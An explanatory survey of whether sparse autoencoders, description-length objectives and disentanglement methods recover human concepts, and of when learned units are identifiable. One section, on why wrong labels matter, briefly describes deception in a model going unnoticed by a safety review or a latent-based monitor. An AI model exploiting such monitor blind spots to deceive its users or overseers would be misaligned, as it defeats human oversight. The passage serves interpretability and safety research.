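# Does unsupervised compression recover human concepts, and how can the match be tested?

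## Compression, concepts and what counts as a match

Unsupervised learning is machine learning from data that carry no labels. A supervised program learns from photographs paired with the right answers ("dog", "bus"), while an unsupervised program receives only the photographs and has to find structure in them. For example, a clustering program that sorts 10,000 photographs into 50 groups by colour and outline may put most of the sunsets into one group, which a person can then look at and name. Language models get most of their training in a similar way, by predicting the next word of text that nobody has annotated for topic or tone. Researchers who look inside such systems often find elements that seem to stand for things people have words for, but they disagree about how closely these elements match human concepts.

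### Compression and the networks that do it

Compression means storing data in fewer bits. Lossless compression lets us rebuild the data exactly. For example, if a row of a scanned page has 60 white dots, then 4 black ones and 136 white ones, a simple code can store those three counts instead of 200 separate dots. Lossy compression saves more space by losing some detail, and this loss is called distortion. For example, a program can replace each small block of sky in a photograph with its average colour, which leaves the clouds slightly blurred.

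No lossless method can shorten every possible file. There are fewer short files than long ones, so if a method shortened them all, some would have to share a code. A method saves space only on data with regularities that it can exploit, and the dot-counting code would make a page of random dots longer. Compression is linked to concepts because a compressor that does well on photographs must somehow exploit what they have in common, which includes edges, surfaces and objects. The same applies to prediction, since a system that predicts the next word well needs few bits to record it. Whether the shortest total code (the description length) tends to use parts that people can name is a separate question.

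An autoencoder is a neural network that learns how to compress its input. An encoder turns the input x into a code z, a decoder turns z into a reconstruction x̂, and training reduces the squared error ‖x̂ − x‖². If x is a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit and z has only 30 entries, the network cannot copy every pixel into z, so it has to find 30 numbers from which it can redraw the digit tolerably well. The error measures only differences between pixel values, not whether z represents features such as loops or strokes.

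The data can be a neural network's activations instead of images. When a trained network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, the vector at each layer has 2,304 numbers for a word such as "bank" in a sentence. Single positions in the vector, called neurons, often respond to several things that look unrelated to people. This property, called polysemanticity, makes the vector hard to interpret one number at a time.

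A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds such a vector from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the code is a latent, and each latent has its own direction in the dictionary. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace the design to the idea that a whole dataset may span a great many concepts while a single sentence or image contains few of them. One common training objective is

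‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the entries in the code and λ sets the price of activity. Another version, TopK, keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose an activation vector is (3, 4) and the SAE's dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the vector exactly from 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, for a total activity of 7, or from 5 units of the third alone, for a total of 5. The penalty favours the single latent because it requires less total activity, regardless of what its direction means to anyone.

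Dictionaries used in practice have many more entries than the vectors they rebuild have dimensions. For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time. The code is longer than the input, but it is economical in that few of its entries are active at once. The latents are varied. Examples that Peng and colleagues collect include protests (in news headlines), people named Katie or Kathryn (in speeches to the US Congress), the Byzantine Empire, and "something that ends in 'it'".

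### Two senses of "concept"

A unit is any learned element that a researcher can examine on its own. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) count any function that gives one number per input as a unit. This includes neurons, directions in activation space and SAE latents. Clusters, topics in a topic model and entries in a learned lexicon are also units.

"Concept" is harder to define, and it has two uses. In the first, a concept is a meaning, such as what a person grasps when they understand the word "dog". Philosophers have not settled what kind of thing that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* gives three main candidates: mental representations, abilities (such as the ability to tell cats from non-cats), and abstract senses that would exist even if no human ever thought of them. In the second use, a concept is its extension, the set of things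 it applies to. The extension of "dog" is all dogs.

Two expressions can apply to the same things but differ in meaning. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, gave the standard example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which may well apply to exactly the same animals.

Most tests of learned units use extensions because a latent has no meaning that anyone can inspect directly. It has a value on every input, and the inputs on which that value exceeds zero form a set. Human labels on the same inputs form another set. A researcher can compare the two sets and count the cases the unit misses and the cases it wrongly includes. The usual overlap scores need nothing more. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) build a theory on this comparison in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They treat a human concept as a set C and a latent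 as the set N of inputs that activate it, and measure error as the share of the data that falls in one set but not the other. In their view, the field already works this way, because people interpret latents by looking at the examples that activate them.

Under this definition, a latent that is active on both tigers and cars picks out a single set, as any other latent does. It seems mixed, or polysemantic, only when compared with a vocabulary that has separate words for tigers and cars. Zhang and colleagues cite the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata, who argued in 2026 that many apparently polysemantic neurons detect a single coherent pattern.

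Comparing extensions also has drawbacks. Quine's problem arises whenever two properties occur together in the test data. If every cat photograph in a collection came from one website that stamps a logo in the corner, a unit for the logo and a unit for cats would be active on the same images, and counting hits and misses could not tell them apart. A yes-or-no comparison also loses information, because people treat membership in many categories as a matter of degree. They judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they also classify apples more quickly.

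Writers also differ on whether a concept needs a description. Peng and colleagues identify concepts through descriptions in ordinary language, so their method cannot find a concept that cannot be described. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information recognisable across contexts, and they allow for concepts that no human phrase fits. The narrower term "human category" is useful for a set of things that people group together, usually under one word.

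### Interpretable, matched, recovered

Someone who reports that a network "has learned the concept of a dog" may be claiming that a unit in the network is interpretable, matched, or a recovered factor. A unit is interpretable if a person can say what it responds to. It is matched if the set of inputs it responds to agrees with a human category. It is a recovered factor if it corresponds to one of the causes that generated the data.

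The last claim depends on a model of how the data arose. For photographs, the causes are fairly concrete, such as the animal, the ground it stood on and the light. For activation vectors, Barez and colleagues write h = D\*z\* + ε, where h is the vector, D\* is a dictionary of true underlying directions, z\* is the amount of each direction and ε is noise. Recovery means finding D\* and z\*, apart from the order and scale of the entries. In a real network, nobody knows D\*, and its existence is an assumption.

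In a hypothetical collection of 2,000 photographs, 400 show furry animals, half of them on grass, and another 300 show grass without a furry animal. A unit that is active on exactly the 200 photographs of furry animals on grass is interpretable, because a person who looks through them can describe the unit correctly within a minute and predict its behaviour on new pictures.

However, the unit does not match any of the human concepts. It misses half the furry animals and 300 of the 500 photographs with grass. If 200 of the photographs show dogs, and half of those dogs are on grass, the unit misses 100 dogs and wrongly includes 100 cats, rabbits and other animals. It is not a recovered factor either, because the animal and the ground are separate causes, and the same dog on a carpet would not activate it. The unit could still be useful for compression. Half the furry animals in this collection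 are on grass, compared with fewer than one in five of the other subjects, and when two things occur together that often, a single entry for the pair can take fewer bits than two separate entries.

A match between a unit and a human concept is informative when the researcher fixes the category beforehand, from a label set, a dictionary or people's own sorting. If any clear phrase counted as a human concept, "furry things on grass" would qualify, and so would the description of every other interpretable unit. Saying that a unit matches a human concept would then add nothing to saying that it is interpretable.

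There are other ways for one of these claims to be true while another is false. A lens slightly distorts a picture towards its corners, and this distortion is a real cause of the pixels, but a unit that tracked it might look like noise to everyone who examined it. The logo unit matches "cat" on the test collection without responding to cats.

Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on a spelling task. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) beginning with that letter. The tokens that activated the latent roughly matched the tokens beginning with the letter in only 5% of cases. The latent for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and the closest description was something like "the letter near the start". Even descriptions of this kind generalized poorly. A rule for the "b" latent scored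 0.93 on held-out tokens, where 1 is perfect agreement, but 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. Spelling is a narrow test, and latents for topics may do better. But *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that, in ordinary text too, changes in what a text meant to people did not correspond to changes in the whole set of active latents.

Researchers can measure recovery only when they know the causes. Korznikov and colleagues therefore generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four reconstructed the data fairly well, capturing about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so recovery is possible under favourable conditions. They also trained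 SAEs on activations from real language models while holding parts of the SAEs at or near random starting values. These SAEs scored almost as well on automated interpretability as normally trained ones, at 0.87 compared with 0.90. Some could still adjust their directions a little, so they were not entirely random, but the result still suggests that a high interpretability score is weak evidence that training has found the factors the network uses.

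### Why a wrong label matters

This matters because people who study the internals of AI systems rely on the labels, often in the hope of judging whether a system is safe. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, take the "sentiment neuron" as their example. OpenAI reported this single unit in 2017, and its activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. They don't think the name is a bad one at first glance, but they worry that readers will assume from it that the neuron matches human judgements of sentiment in cases nobody has checked. They also worry that researchers are slow to look for exceptions because they would like to find human concepts in networks. They would give the unit a new word, as a reminder that it is a machine concept with some overlap with a human one.

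Barez and colleagues describe how this could go wrong in a safety review. A team picks the 1,000 latents that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none of them contributes causally to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. But latents with harmless-sounding descriptions may be driving the deception. They add that a coherent description is not enough to show that the network uses a latent in its later computation; researchers have to change the latent and observe the effect.

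The gap between learned and human concepts might shrink as models grow. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) discusses the conjecture that all neural systems develop the same concepts once they are large enough, perhaps only if they share an environment or a task. Hewitt and colleagues expect the reverse, because a system that outperforms people presumably draws distinctions that people do not. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the view that different models arrive at similar computations, but much less for the view that their internal representations agree, which is the kind of convergence that would help here.

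How much a loose label matters also depends on its use. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for discovery, such as finding which themes in a headline predict clicks. A researcher can then treat the label as a hypothesis and test it on new headlines without the SAE. But a monitor meant to raise an alarm whenever a model deceives its user relies on the latent itself, so it misses any deception that doesn't activate the latent.

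## How the length of a code selects units

Two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations about equally well with very different latents. One may have a small dictionary with many latents active at once, and the other a huge dictionary with only a few active. Reconstruction error therefore cannot be used to choose between them, and minimising only the number of active latents would keep enlarging the dictionary until every example had its own entry. Counting the bits in the whole code gives a more balanced comparison, and some researchers hope it also picks out units that people find natural.

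### What each objective counts

The earliest way of counting is the two-part code, which Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains with sequences of 10,000 bits. A sender first transmits a hypothesis H about the data x, and then the data encoded with its help. The best hypothesis minimises

L(H) + L(x|H), where L(x|H) = −log₂ P(x|H).

Suppose a 10,000-bit sequence has about four times as many 0s as 1s. A hypothesis H that states this ratio takes only a few bits and shortens the encoded data to about 7,200 bits. A hypothesis that lists the whole sequence leaves no data to encode, but takes 10,000 bits itself. The code keeps every detail of the data, with regularities described in H and accidental details in the encoded data. Because the total length includes both parts, adding a unit to H shortens the total only if the unit saves more bits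 on the data than its own description takes.

The result depends on how the sender encodes H. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be short under one code and very long under another, which makes the choice somewhat arbitrary. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that with a neural network, the sender must also round the parameters to some precision, and that precision changes the balance between the two terms. A prequential code avoids the problem because nobody has to transmit the parameters. The sender and receiver train the same model on the data sent so far and use it to predict the next item.

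Grünwald considers it a strength that description length makes sense even when none of the hypotheses is true. This is also a limitation for anyone hoping to recover the causes of the data, because the shortest of several codes may contain none of those causes.

For text, the second term is the usual training loss of a language model. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the code length of a text as approximately

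Σᵢ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the i-th token. A token that the model predicted with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one that it gave a probability of 1/1,000 costs about 10. A technique called arithmetic coding turns such predictions into a file of almost exactly this length, so *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) describes the standard training of language models as maximum compression. Every token is worth keeping exactly, and a bit saved on a comma counts as much as a bit saved on the word that decides what a sentence means.

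This sum leaves out L(H). The receiver needs the model to decode the text, so strictly the parameters also count, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) acknowledges. Two billion parameters at 16 bits each would add 32 billion bits. The sum also has no term for the model's internal units, and two models that make the same predictions have the same loss even if their internal units differ. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) adds that the theory linking prediction to compression gives no guarantees for actual large language models.

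Lossy codes need a rule about which losses matter. Rate-distortion theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon, defines the smallest possible rate as

R(δ) = min I(X; X̃), with the average distortion d(x, x̃) no greater than δ.

Here X is the original, X̃ is its compressed form, and I(X; X̃) is their mutual information, the number of bits that the compressed form carries about the original, which compression tries to minimize. The distortion function d determines what is worth keeping, and someone has to choose it. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, call an arbitrary choice of d "an arbitrary feature selection". They give the example of speech. A transcript takes far fewer bits than the sound wave and keeps all the words, but it loses nearly everything by a measure that compares sound waves.

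Their alternative is to name a second variable Y, such as the transcript, and to keep only what helps to predict it. The information bottleneck minimises

I(X̃; X) − β I(X̃; Y),

where β sets the value of information about Y. At β = 0 the best code maps everything to a single point, and as β grows the code becomes more detailed.

To see how much these choices matter, imagine eight equally common photographs, one for each combination of subject (dog or bus), ground (grass or road) and time (day or night). A lossless code takes 3 bits per photograph and keeps all three properties. If only 1 bit is available and distortion is squared pixel error, the best code probably records day or night, because darkness changes almost every pixel. With the information bottleneck and Y as the name of the subject, the best 1-bit code records dog or bus. However, the human concept entered through Y. If Y is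 a set of human labels, agreement with those labels is what the method optimises, and the learning is no longer unsupervised. (Researchers have also turned the formula round, to ask how efficiently human vocabularies compress the world.)

### An SAE as a message

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a two-part code for activations. For each activation vector, the sender transmits which latents are active and how strongly. The sender also transmits the decoder, but only once, so its share of the cost per vector becomes negligible in a large dataset and they leave it out. If L₀ latents are active out of a dictionary of D, the remaining cost is at most about

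L₀ × (B + log₂ D),

where B is the number of bits per value and log₂ D is the number of bits needed to say which latent it belongs to. Making the code sparser lowers L₀, but reaching the same accuracy then usually takes a larger dictionary.

They apply the bound to an open-source SAE for GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. About 65 of the SAE's 25,000 latents are active per token. With 7 bits for each value and 14.6 bits to identify each active latent, describing a token's activations takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. They also consider a hypothetical dictionary with a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one latent would be active at a time, but they report that the description would take 13,993 bits.

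The last figure doesn't follow from their formula. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so naming one sequence takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. The value of the single active latent adds 7 bits, for a total of 2,006. A reader questioned the figure under the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression*, and one of the authors replied that they had multiplied 1,999 by 7. With the correction, the SAE's code is still the shortest of the three, but its advantage over the sparsest code falls from tenfold to about 1.4-fold. The sparsest code, which was the longest in the original figures, also becomes much shorter than the raw activations.

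A larger problem with this comparison is that no real dataset contains every possible sequence. A dataset of a billion tokens has at most a billion activation vectors, so a dictionary that memorised them all would need only 30 bits to name an entry and 7 for its value. That is 37 bits per token, far fewer than the SAE needs. But the bound omits L(H), the length of the decoder. Each entry in the memorising dictionary is a vector of 768 numbers, which takes another 5,376 bits and is used for only one token. The SAE's dictionary, spread over a billion tokens, adds about 0.13 bits per token. The argument against memorising therefore depends on L(H), which can be safely dropped only when the dictionary is small compared with the data.

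The SAE is also lossy, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge. It captures 93% of the variance, while the other two codes lose nothing beyond rounding. Rate-distortion theory implies that an ideal code for 768 numbers that may lose 7% of the variance needs at most 768 × ½ log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1,473 bits, and fewer if the numbers are correlated. That is close to the SAE's 1,405. Both figures are upper limits and the ideal code may be impractical, but the GPT-2 example does not show that sparse codes are much shorter than dense ones of equal accuracy.

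In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) make a fairer comparison by fixing the distortion and adding up the lengths of four parts of the code: the names of the active units, their values, the correction that brings the remaining error down to the allowed level, and each vector's share of the dictionary. They studied DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. To choose the distortion, they degraded the model's activations until performance on other tasks fell. Performance held up at a 20% loss of variance for classifying images and outlining objects in them, but only up to about 10% for judging depth.

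Fel and colleagues use blocks of directions that switch on together as units, and an ordinary SAE is the special case with one direction per block. Picking 16 blocks of three directions from 8,192 takes about 164 bits, while picking 48 separate latents from 24,576 takes about 497, but the sender must transmit all three values for every active block. In their main comparison, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest code, which was shorter than the ordinary SAE's at every dictionary size and level of sparsity they tried. They are more confident that blocks shorten the code than they are about the exact block size, because code length changed little near the best size, and in one variant the best size was sometimes close to a single direction.

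Changing the code also changes what counts as one unit. In an older image network, a single block covered curves of every orientation, whereas each SAE latent covered only a narrow range of angles. Minimizing description length can select only among the kinds of unit the code allows, and an SAE cannot represent a curve and its variable angle as one unit.

### Strokes in handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their approach on MNIST, a standard dataset of small images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, and compared only those that reached a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. This avoids the uneven comparison in the GPT-2 example. They then rounded the latents' values as coarsely as they could without noticeably raising the error, which left about 5 bits per value. Finally, they calculated the average number of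 bits each latent needed, given how often it took each value, and added these averages up.

The shortest code came from an SAE of intermediate size, whose latents looked like strokes, fairly long line segments that could belong to several different digits. With larger dictionaries and fewer active latents, the code was longer because identifying the active latents took more bits, and the latents looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. With smaller dictionaries and more active latents, the values of the active latents took up most of the code. Those latents looked like dots and small fragments or, at the extreme, like dense patterns spread across the image.

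This is the paper's most direct evidence that a short code can favour units people recognise, but it covers only one simple dataset, and "stroke" is the researchers' own description of a random sample of latents. They didn't ask other people to judge the latents or compare them with the pen movements that produced the digits. In the terms of the previous section, the latents are interpretable, but nobody has shown that they match a category fixed beforehand. Including the dictionary in the code length could also shift the optimum towards fewer latents. At 5 bits per number, every thousand latents would add about 65 bits per image when spread over MNIST's 60,000 training images.

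The researchers trained the SAEs in the usual way and calculated their description lengths only afterwards, to choose among them.

### When two properties occur together

A code with fewer active latents does not always use fewer bits. Suppose 10% of a set of photographs show a furry animal and 10% show grass. An SAE could learn one unit for each property and activate both for a furry animal on grass. Or it could learn three units that are never active together: furry animal without grass, grass without a furry animal, and furry animal on grass. Both can rebuild the data equally well.

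If a unit is active with probability p, recording whether it is active takes an average of H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is the unit's entropy. For p = 0.1 this is 0.469 bits, so the two-unit code always takes 0.938 bits. The length of the three-unit code depends on how often the properties coincide. If they are independent, 1% of the photographs show both, 9% show only the first and 9% show only the second, so the code takes 2 × 0.4365 + 0.0808, or 0.954 bits.

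| Photographs with both properties | Active units, two-unit code | Active units, three-unit code | Bits, two-unit code | Bits, three-unit code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2.5% | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 9% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.938 | 0.598 |

The three-unit code is sparser in every row, because one unit is active instead of two whenever both properties are present. Its description length is shorter only once the overlap reaches about 2.5% of the photographs, or a quarter of those with either property. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore suggest that choosing SAEs by description length could limit some of the needless feature splitting in trained SAEs.

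However, description length doesn't always lead to human categories. In the bottom row, the shorter code has no unit for furry animals in general.

With hierarchies, by contrast, the shorter code can contain an ordinary concept that the sparser code lacks. Suppose 20% of inputs concern animals and half of those concern birds. An ordinary SAE could have one latent for birds and another for all other animals, which would use 0.938 bits and 0.2 active latents per input on average. A tree-shaped code would have a unit for all animals, including birds, and would encode whether the animal is a bird only when that unit is active. This takes 0.722 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.922 bits, although the average number of active latents rises to 0.3.

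### Codes that a person can read

All these code lengths apply only if the sender encodes each unit separately. A joint code could exploit the overlap between units. When 9% of the photographs show both properties, the best code for the four possible cases (neither, animal only, grass only, both) takes 0.595 bits, whichever set of units the SAE uses. So with joint coding, the number of bits would give no reason to prefer two units to three.

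Ayonrinde and colleagues have a reason for coding units separately. A short code need not be readable. A powerful nonlinear decoder might shorten the code further, but the meaning of each entry could then depend on all the others, and 25,000 latents already form more than 312 million pairs. They therefore add a condition called independent additivity:

e(z) ≈ Σᵢ e(zᵢ),

where e(z) is the explanation of the whole code and e(zᵢ) is the explanation of a single latent. A person can then understand the latents one at a time and combine the results. Their example in words is "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball", which together make a big blue bouncy ball. The tree-shaped code for animals and birds also qualifies, because a person can understand each tree without looking at the others.

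An SAE with a linear decoder satisfies independent additivity for vectors, since it rebuilds the activation by adding up directions. The descriptions of those directions may not add up in the same way, since a fake diamond is not a diamond with the added property of being fake. Independent additivity also makes units easier to read without making them match human categories, since a unit for furry animals on grass satisfies it too. The more recent framework *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) also combines short descriptions with a requirement that the parts compose, and gives a condition under which simplifying a representation is guaranteed to improve the explanation.

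Requiring each latent to stand for one concept can also make the code worse. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) measure rate as the average number of active latents and limit how far a latent may mix the true concepts. They prove that tightening this limit can never lower the rate achievable at a given distortion. This follows from the definitions, because a stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from. In their toy model, concepts are either on or off and have perpendicular directions. There, whenever the best SAE at a given rate mixes concepts, an unmixed SAE needs more active latents on average to reconstruct the data equally well.

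Mencattini and colleagues' formulas show how one latent can come to mix several properties even when those properties are uncorrelated. Suppose three independent properties each occur in 60% of inputs, and the SAE has only two latents. If each latent represents one property, the third is lost and the average squared error is 0.6. If one latent instead represents a pair of properties, it is wrong only when exactly one of them is present, and the error falls to 0.48. Properties this common are hardly sparse, but mixing also lowers the error for rarer properties that usually appear together. They conclude that reducing the mixing without increasing rate or distortion requires changing the training data. This conclusion depends on a toy model with perpendicular concept directions, which real activations may not have.

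Researchers also have to decide what the code should describe. SAEs give short descriptions of activations, whereas *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) splits a network's parameters into parts so that those used on any one input take as few bits as possible to describe. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) continues this approach but treats the length of the parameter description as only a stand-in for the goal, a short description of the computation. The units that give the shortest code for a network's activations may not give the simplest account of how the network uses those activations.

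## Why equally good compression can produce different units

Description length can distinguish between two sets of units only if one gives a shorter code. Some sets fit the data equally well and take exactly the same number of bits, even though every unit in one set is a mixture of the units in the other. More data or a better compressor will not break such a tie, so any preference for one set has to come from something other than description length. Researchers call the causes of the data identifiable when the data and the objective determine a single set of factors, apart from their order and scale.

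### Two causes and a rotation

Suppose a program makes pictures of a ball from two numbers, z₁ for the ball's height in the frame and z₂ for its brightness. It picks each number independently from a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and a decoder g turns the pair into a picture, x = g(z₁, z₂). Someone else could describe the same pictures with two other numbers, which come from rotating the first pair by 45 degrees:

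u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Both have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For Gaussian variables like these, zero covariance means independence, so the pair (u₁, u₂) has exactly the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). A second decoder can undo the rotation and then draw the picture as before:

x = g((u₁ − u₂)/√2, (u₁ + u₂)/√2).

The two models give every picture x the same probability p(x), so they also give it the same code length, −log₂ p(x). The second decoder doesn't need a longer description either. If g is a neural network, the rotation can be multiplied into the weights of its first layer without adding parameters.

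The units are different, though. Raising the ball without changing its brightness changes z₁ alone, but it changes both u₁ and u₂. People have words for "high" and "bright", but not for the mixture that u₁ measures. A unit that is active whenever u₁ is above 0 agrees with the category "ball in the upper half" on 75% of the pictures, compared with 50% for an unrelated unit that is active half the time.

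Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the same thing can happen with any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. There are always infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, while

∂fᵢ(z)/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere.

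Every new unit depends on every old one. The factors don't have to be Gaussian, because the proof first converts them to Gaussian values. It replaces each factor with its percentile, converts the percentile to the matching Gaussian value, rotates the values, and then reverses the first two steps. For example, suppose height and brightness are independent and both spread evenly between 0 and 1. A ball with height 0.84 and brightness 0.50 becomes (1, 0) in Gaussian values, (0.71, −0.71) after the rotation and (0.76, 0.24) at the end. The new numbers are also independent and spread evenly over the same range.

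An unsupervised method receives only the pictures. Height and brightness could have caused them, but u₁ and u₂ could have caused exactly the same pictures, so the method can't determine which pair did. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method needs inductive biases, which are built-in preferences among solutions that fit equally well, and that the data must suit those preferences. Their proof covers only independent factors, though they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

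A person who looked at the pictures would presumably report height and brightness. That preference comes from the person, because nothing in the distribution of the pictures favors it.

### The beta-VAE and what it was meant to do

In the late 2010s, many researchers hoped that pressure to compress would supply the right preference. They wanted disentangled representations, in which each unit follows one cause of the data, and most of their methods were versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE). The encoder of a VAE gives a mean and a spread for each entry of the code instead of a single number, and the decoder works from a random sample. The beta-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues proposed in 2017, maximises

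E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

averaged over the data. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for the picture x, and p(z) is a fixed distribution of independent standard Gaussians. The divergence between them (KL) is roughly the number of bits that the code spends on the picture. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a higher β makes each bit more expensive. Averaged over all pictures, the second term equals I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)), so a higher β both limits how much the code carries about the picture and pushes its entries towards independence.

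Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe the intuition that recovering the true factors should be the most efficient way to compress the data and still reconstruct it well. Suppose a good reconstruction of the ball pictures needs both height and brightness to within 0.1. Each then takes log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits, for a total of 6.6. The rotated units take exactly the same number of bits.

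Now suppose an error of 0.5 in brightness is acceptable, so brightness takes only 1 bit. Separate units for height and brightness then need 4.3 bits in total. The rotated units still need 6.6 bits. Both have to be precise because an error in either one changes the height.

Lossy compression with separately coded units can therefore favour one pair of units over the other when the factors need different precision. But which pair it favours does not depend on what produced the pictures. If u₁ and u₂ were the real causes, it would still wrongly favour height and brightness.

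### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also tested such methods in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods with six strengths of regularisation each (β is the strength in a beta-VAE), on seven data sets, and repeated every combination with 50 random seeds. They knew the factors behind every image. One data set showed simple shapes, and another placed those shapes on random patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*.

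They scored the models on six measures of disentanglement. The mutual information gap, for example, is

(1/K) Σₖ [I(vₐ; zₖ) − I(v_b; zₖ)] / H(zₖ),

where K is the number of factors, and vₐ and v_b are the two units that carry the most information about the factor zₖ. A high score means that one unit carries much more about each factor than any other unit does. The rotated units in the ball example would score 0, because u₁ and u₂ carry equal amounts of information about height, and also about brightness.

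The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores, on average. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

This would matter less if researchers could pick out the good runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues tried reconstruction error, the KL term, the whole training objective and an estimate of how strongly the code's entries depended on one another, but none of these tracked the disentanglement scores consistently. They also tested whether the settings that scored best in one case worked in another. With a new seed but the same data set and measure, the chosen settings equalled or beat a randomly selected model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, only slightly better than chance, when the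 measure changed as well.

Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably need fewer labelled examples to learn a later task. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets, with similar results. It also found that the measures differed systematically in which models they rated as disentangled.

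These figures describe small networks from 2019 whose codes had ten entries, and each method had only six preset strengths, so they don't show how well current methods work. SAEs trained on the same activations still learn partly different latents when their seeds differ. The theorem applies to current methods too, because it doesn't depend on the size or design of the network.

### Assumptions that restore identifiability

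The theorem allows any decoder and any independent factors, and stricter assumptions can rule out the tie. If the decoder must be linear, for instance, the percentile step in the proof is not available, and rotating the factors usually makes them dependent. Two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, in which the two coordinates are no longer independent. Independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, uses this dependence to recover independent factors from linear mixtures, provided that the factors are not Gaussian (Comon, 1994).

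Sparsity is another useful assumption, but only if the data are sparse. Suppose most inputs contain only one factor. An input at (1, 0) has absolute activities that sum to 1, but the rotation turns it into (0.71, −0.71), which has a sum of 1.41. A penalty on activity like the one in an SAE would therefore favour the original factors. With the Gaussian factors of the ball pictures, the average sum is 1.60 both before and after the rotation, so the same penalty favours neither pair.

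Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, assume much less about the decoder, but require data that come in several labelled classes. In their model, x = f(z), where f is an unknown smooth, invertible function and z lists the concepts behind x. A grid of 1s and 0s records which classes are linked to which concepts. For example, an invented collection of animal pictures might have this grid:

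| Concept | Shark | Green turtle | Snapping turtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lives in the sea | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Has a shell | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Their main condition is structural diversity. For every concept, some class must have it, and one or more other classes must lack it but together have all the remaining concepts. The grid meets this condition because each animal lacks exactly one concept and has the other two.

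The learner must match the distribution of pictures within each class without using more links between classes and units than the true model has. This limit rules out the rotation. The grid has six links. If a learner mixed "lives in the sea" and "has a shell" into two rotated units, each unit would generally vary across all three classes, for a total of eight links.

Zheng and colleagues also assume that the concepts are independent once the class is known, and they add some technical conditions on how much the data vary. They prove that the learner recovers every concept linked to the classes, although the units may be in a different order and each may differ by an invertible change of scale. The learner also separates these concepts from properties that don't depend on the class, such as lighting, but those properties may remain mixed with one another unless the learner makes further assumptions.

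The guarantee weakens gradually as the classes become less diverse. Comparing two classes can still separate what is unique to one from everything in the other. But if every breed of dog barks and is furry, comparing breeds cannot separate barking from fur.

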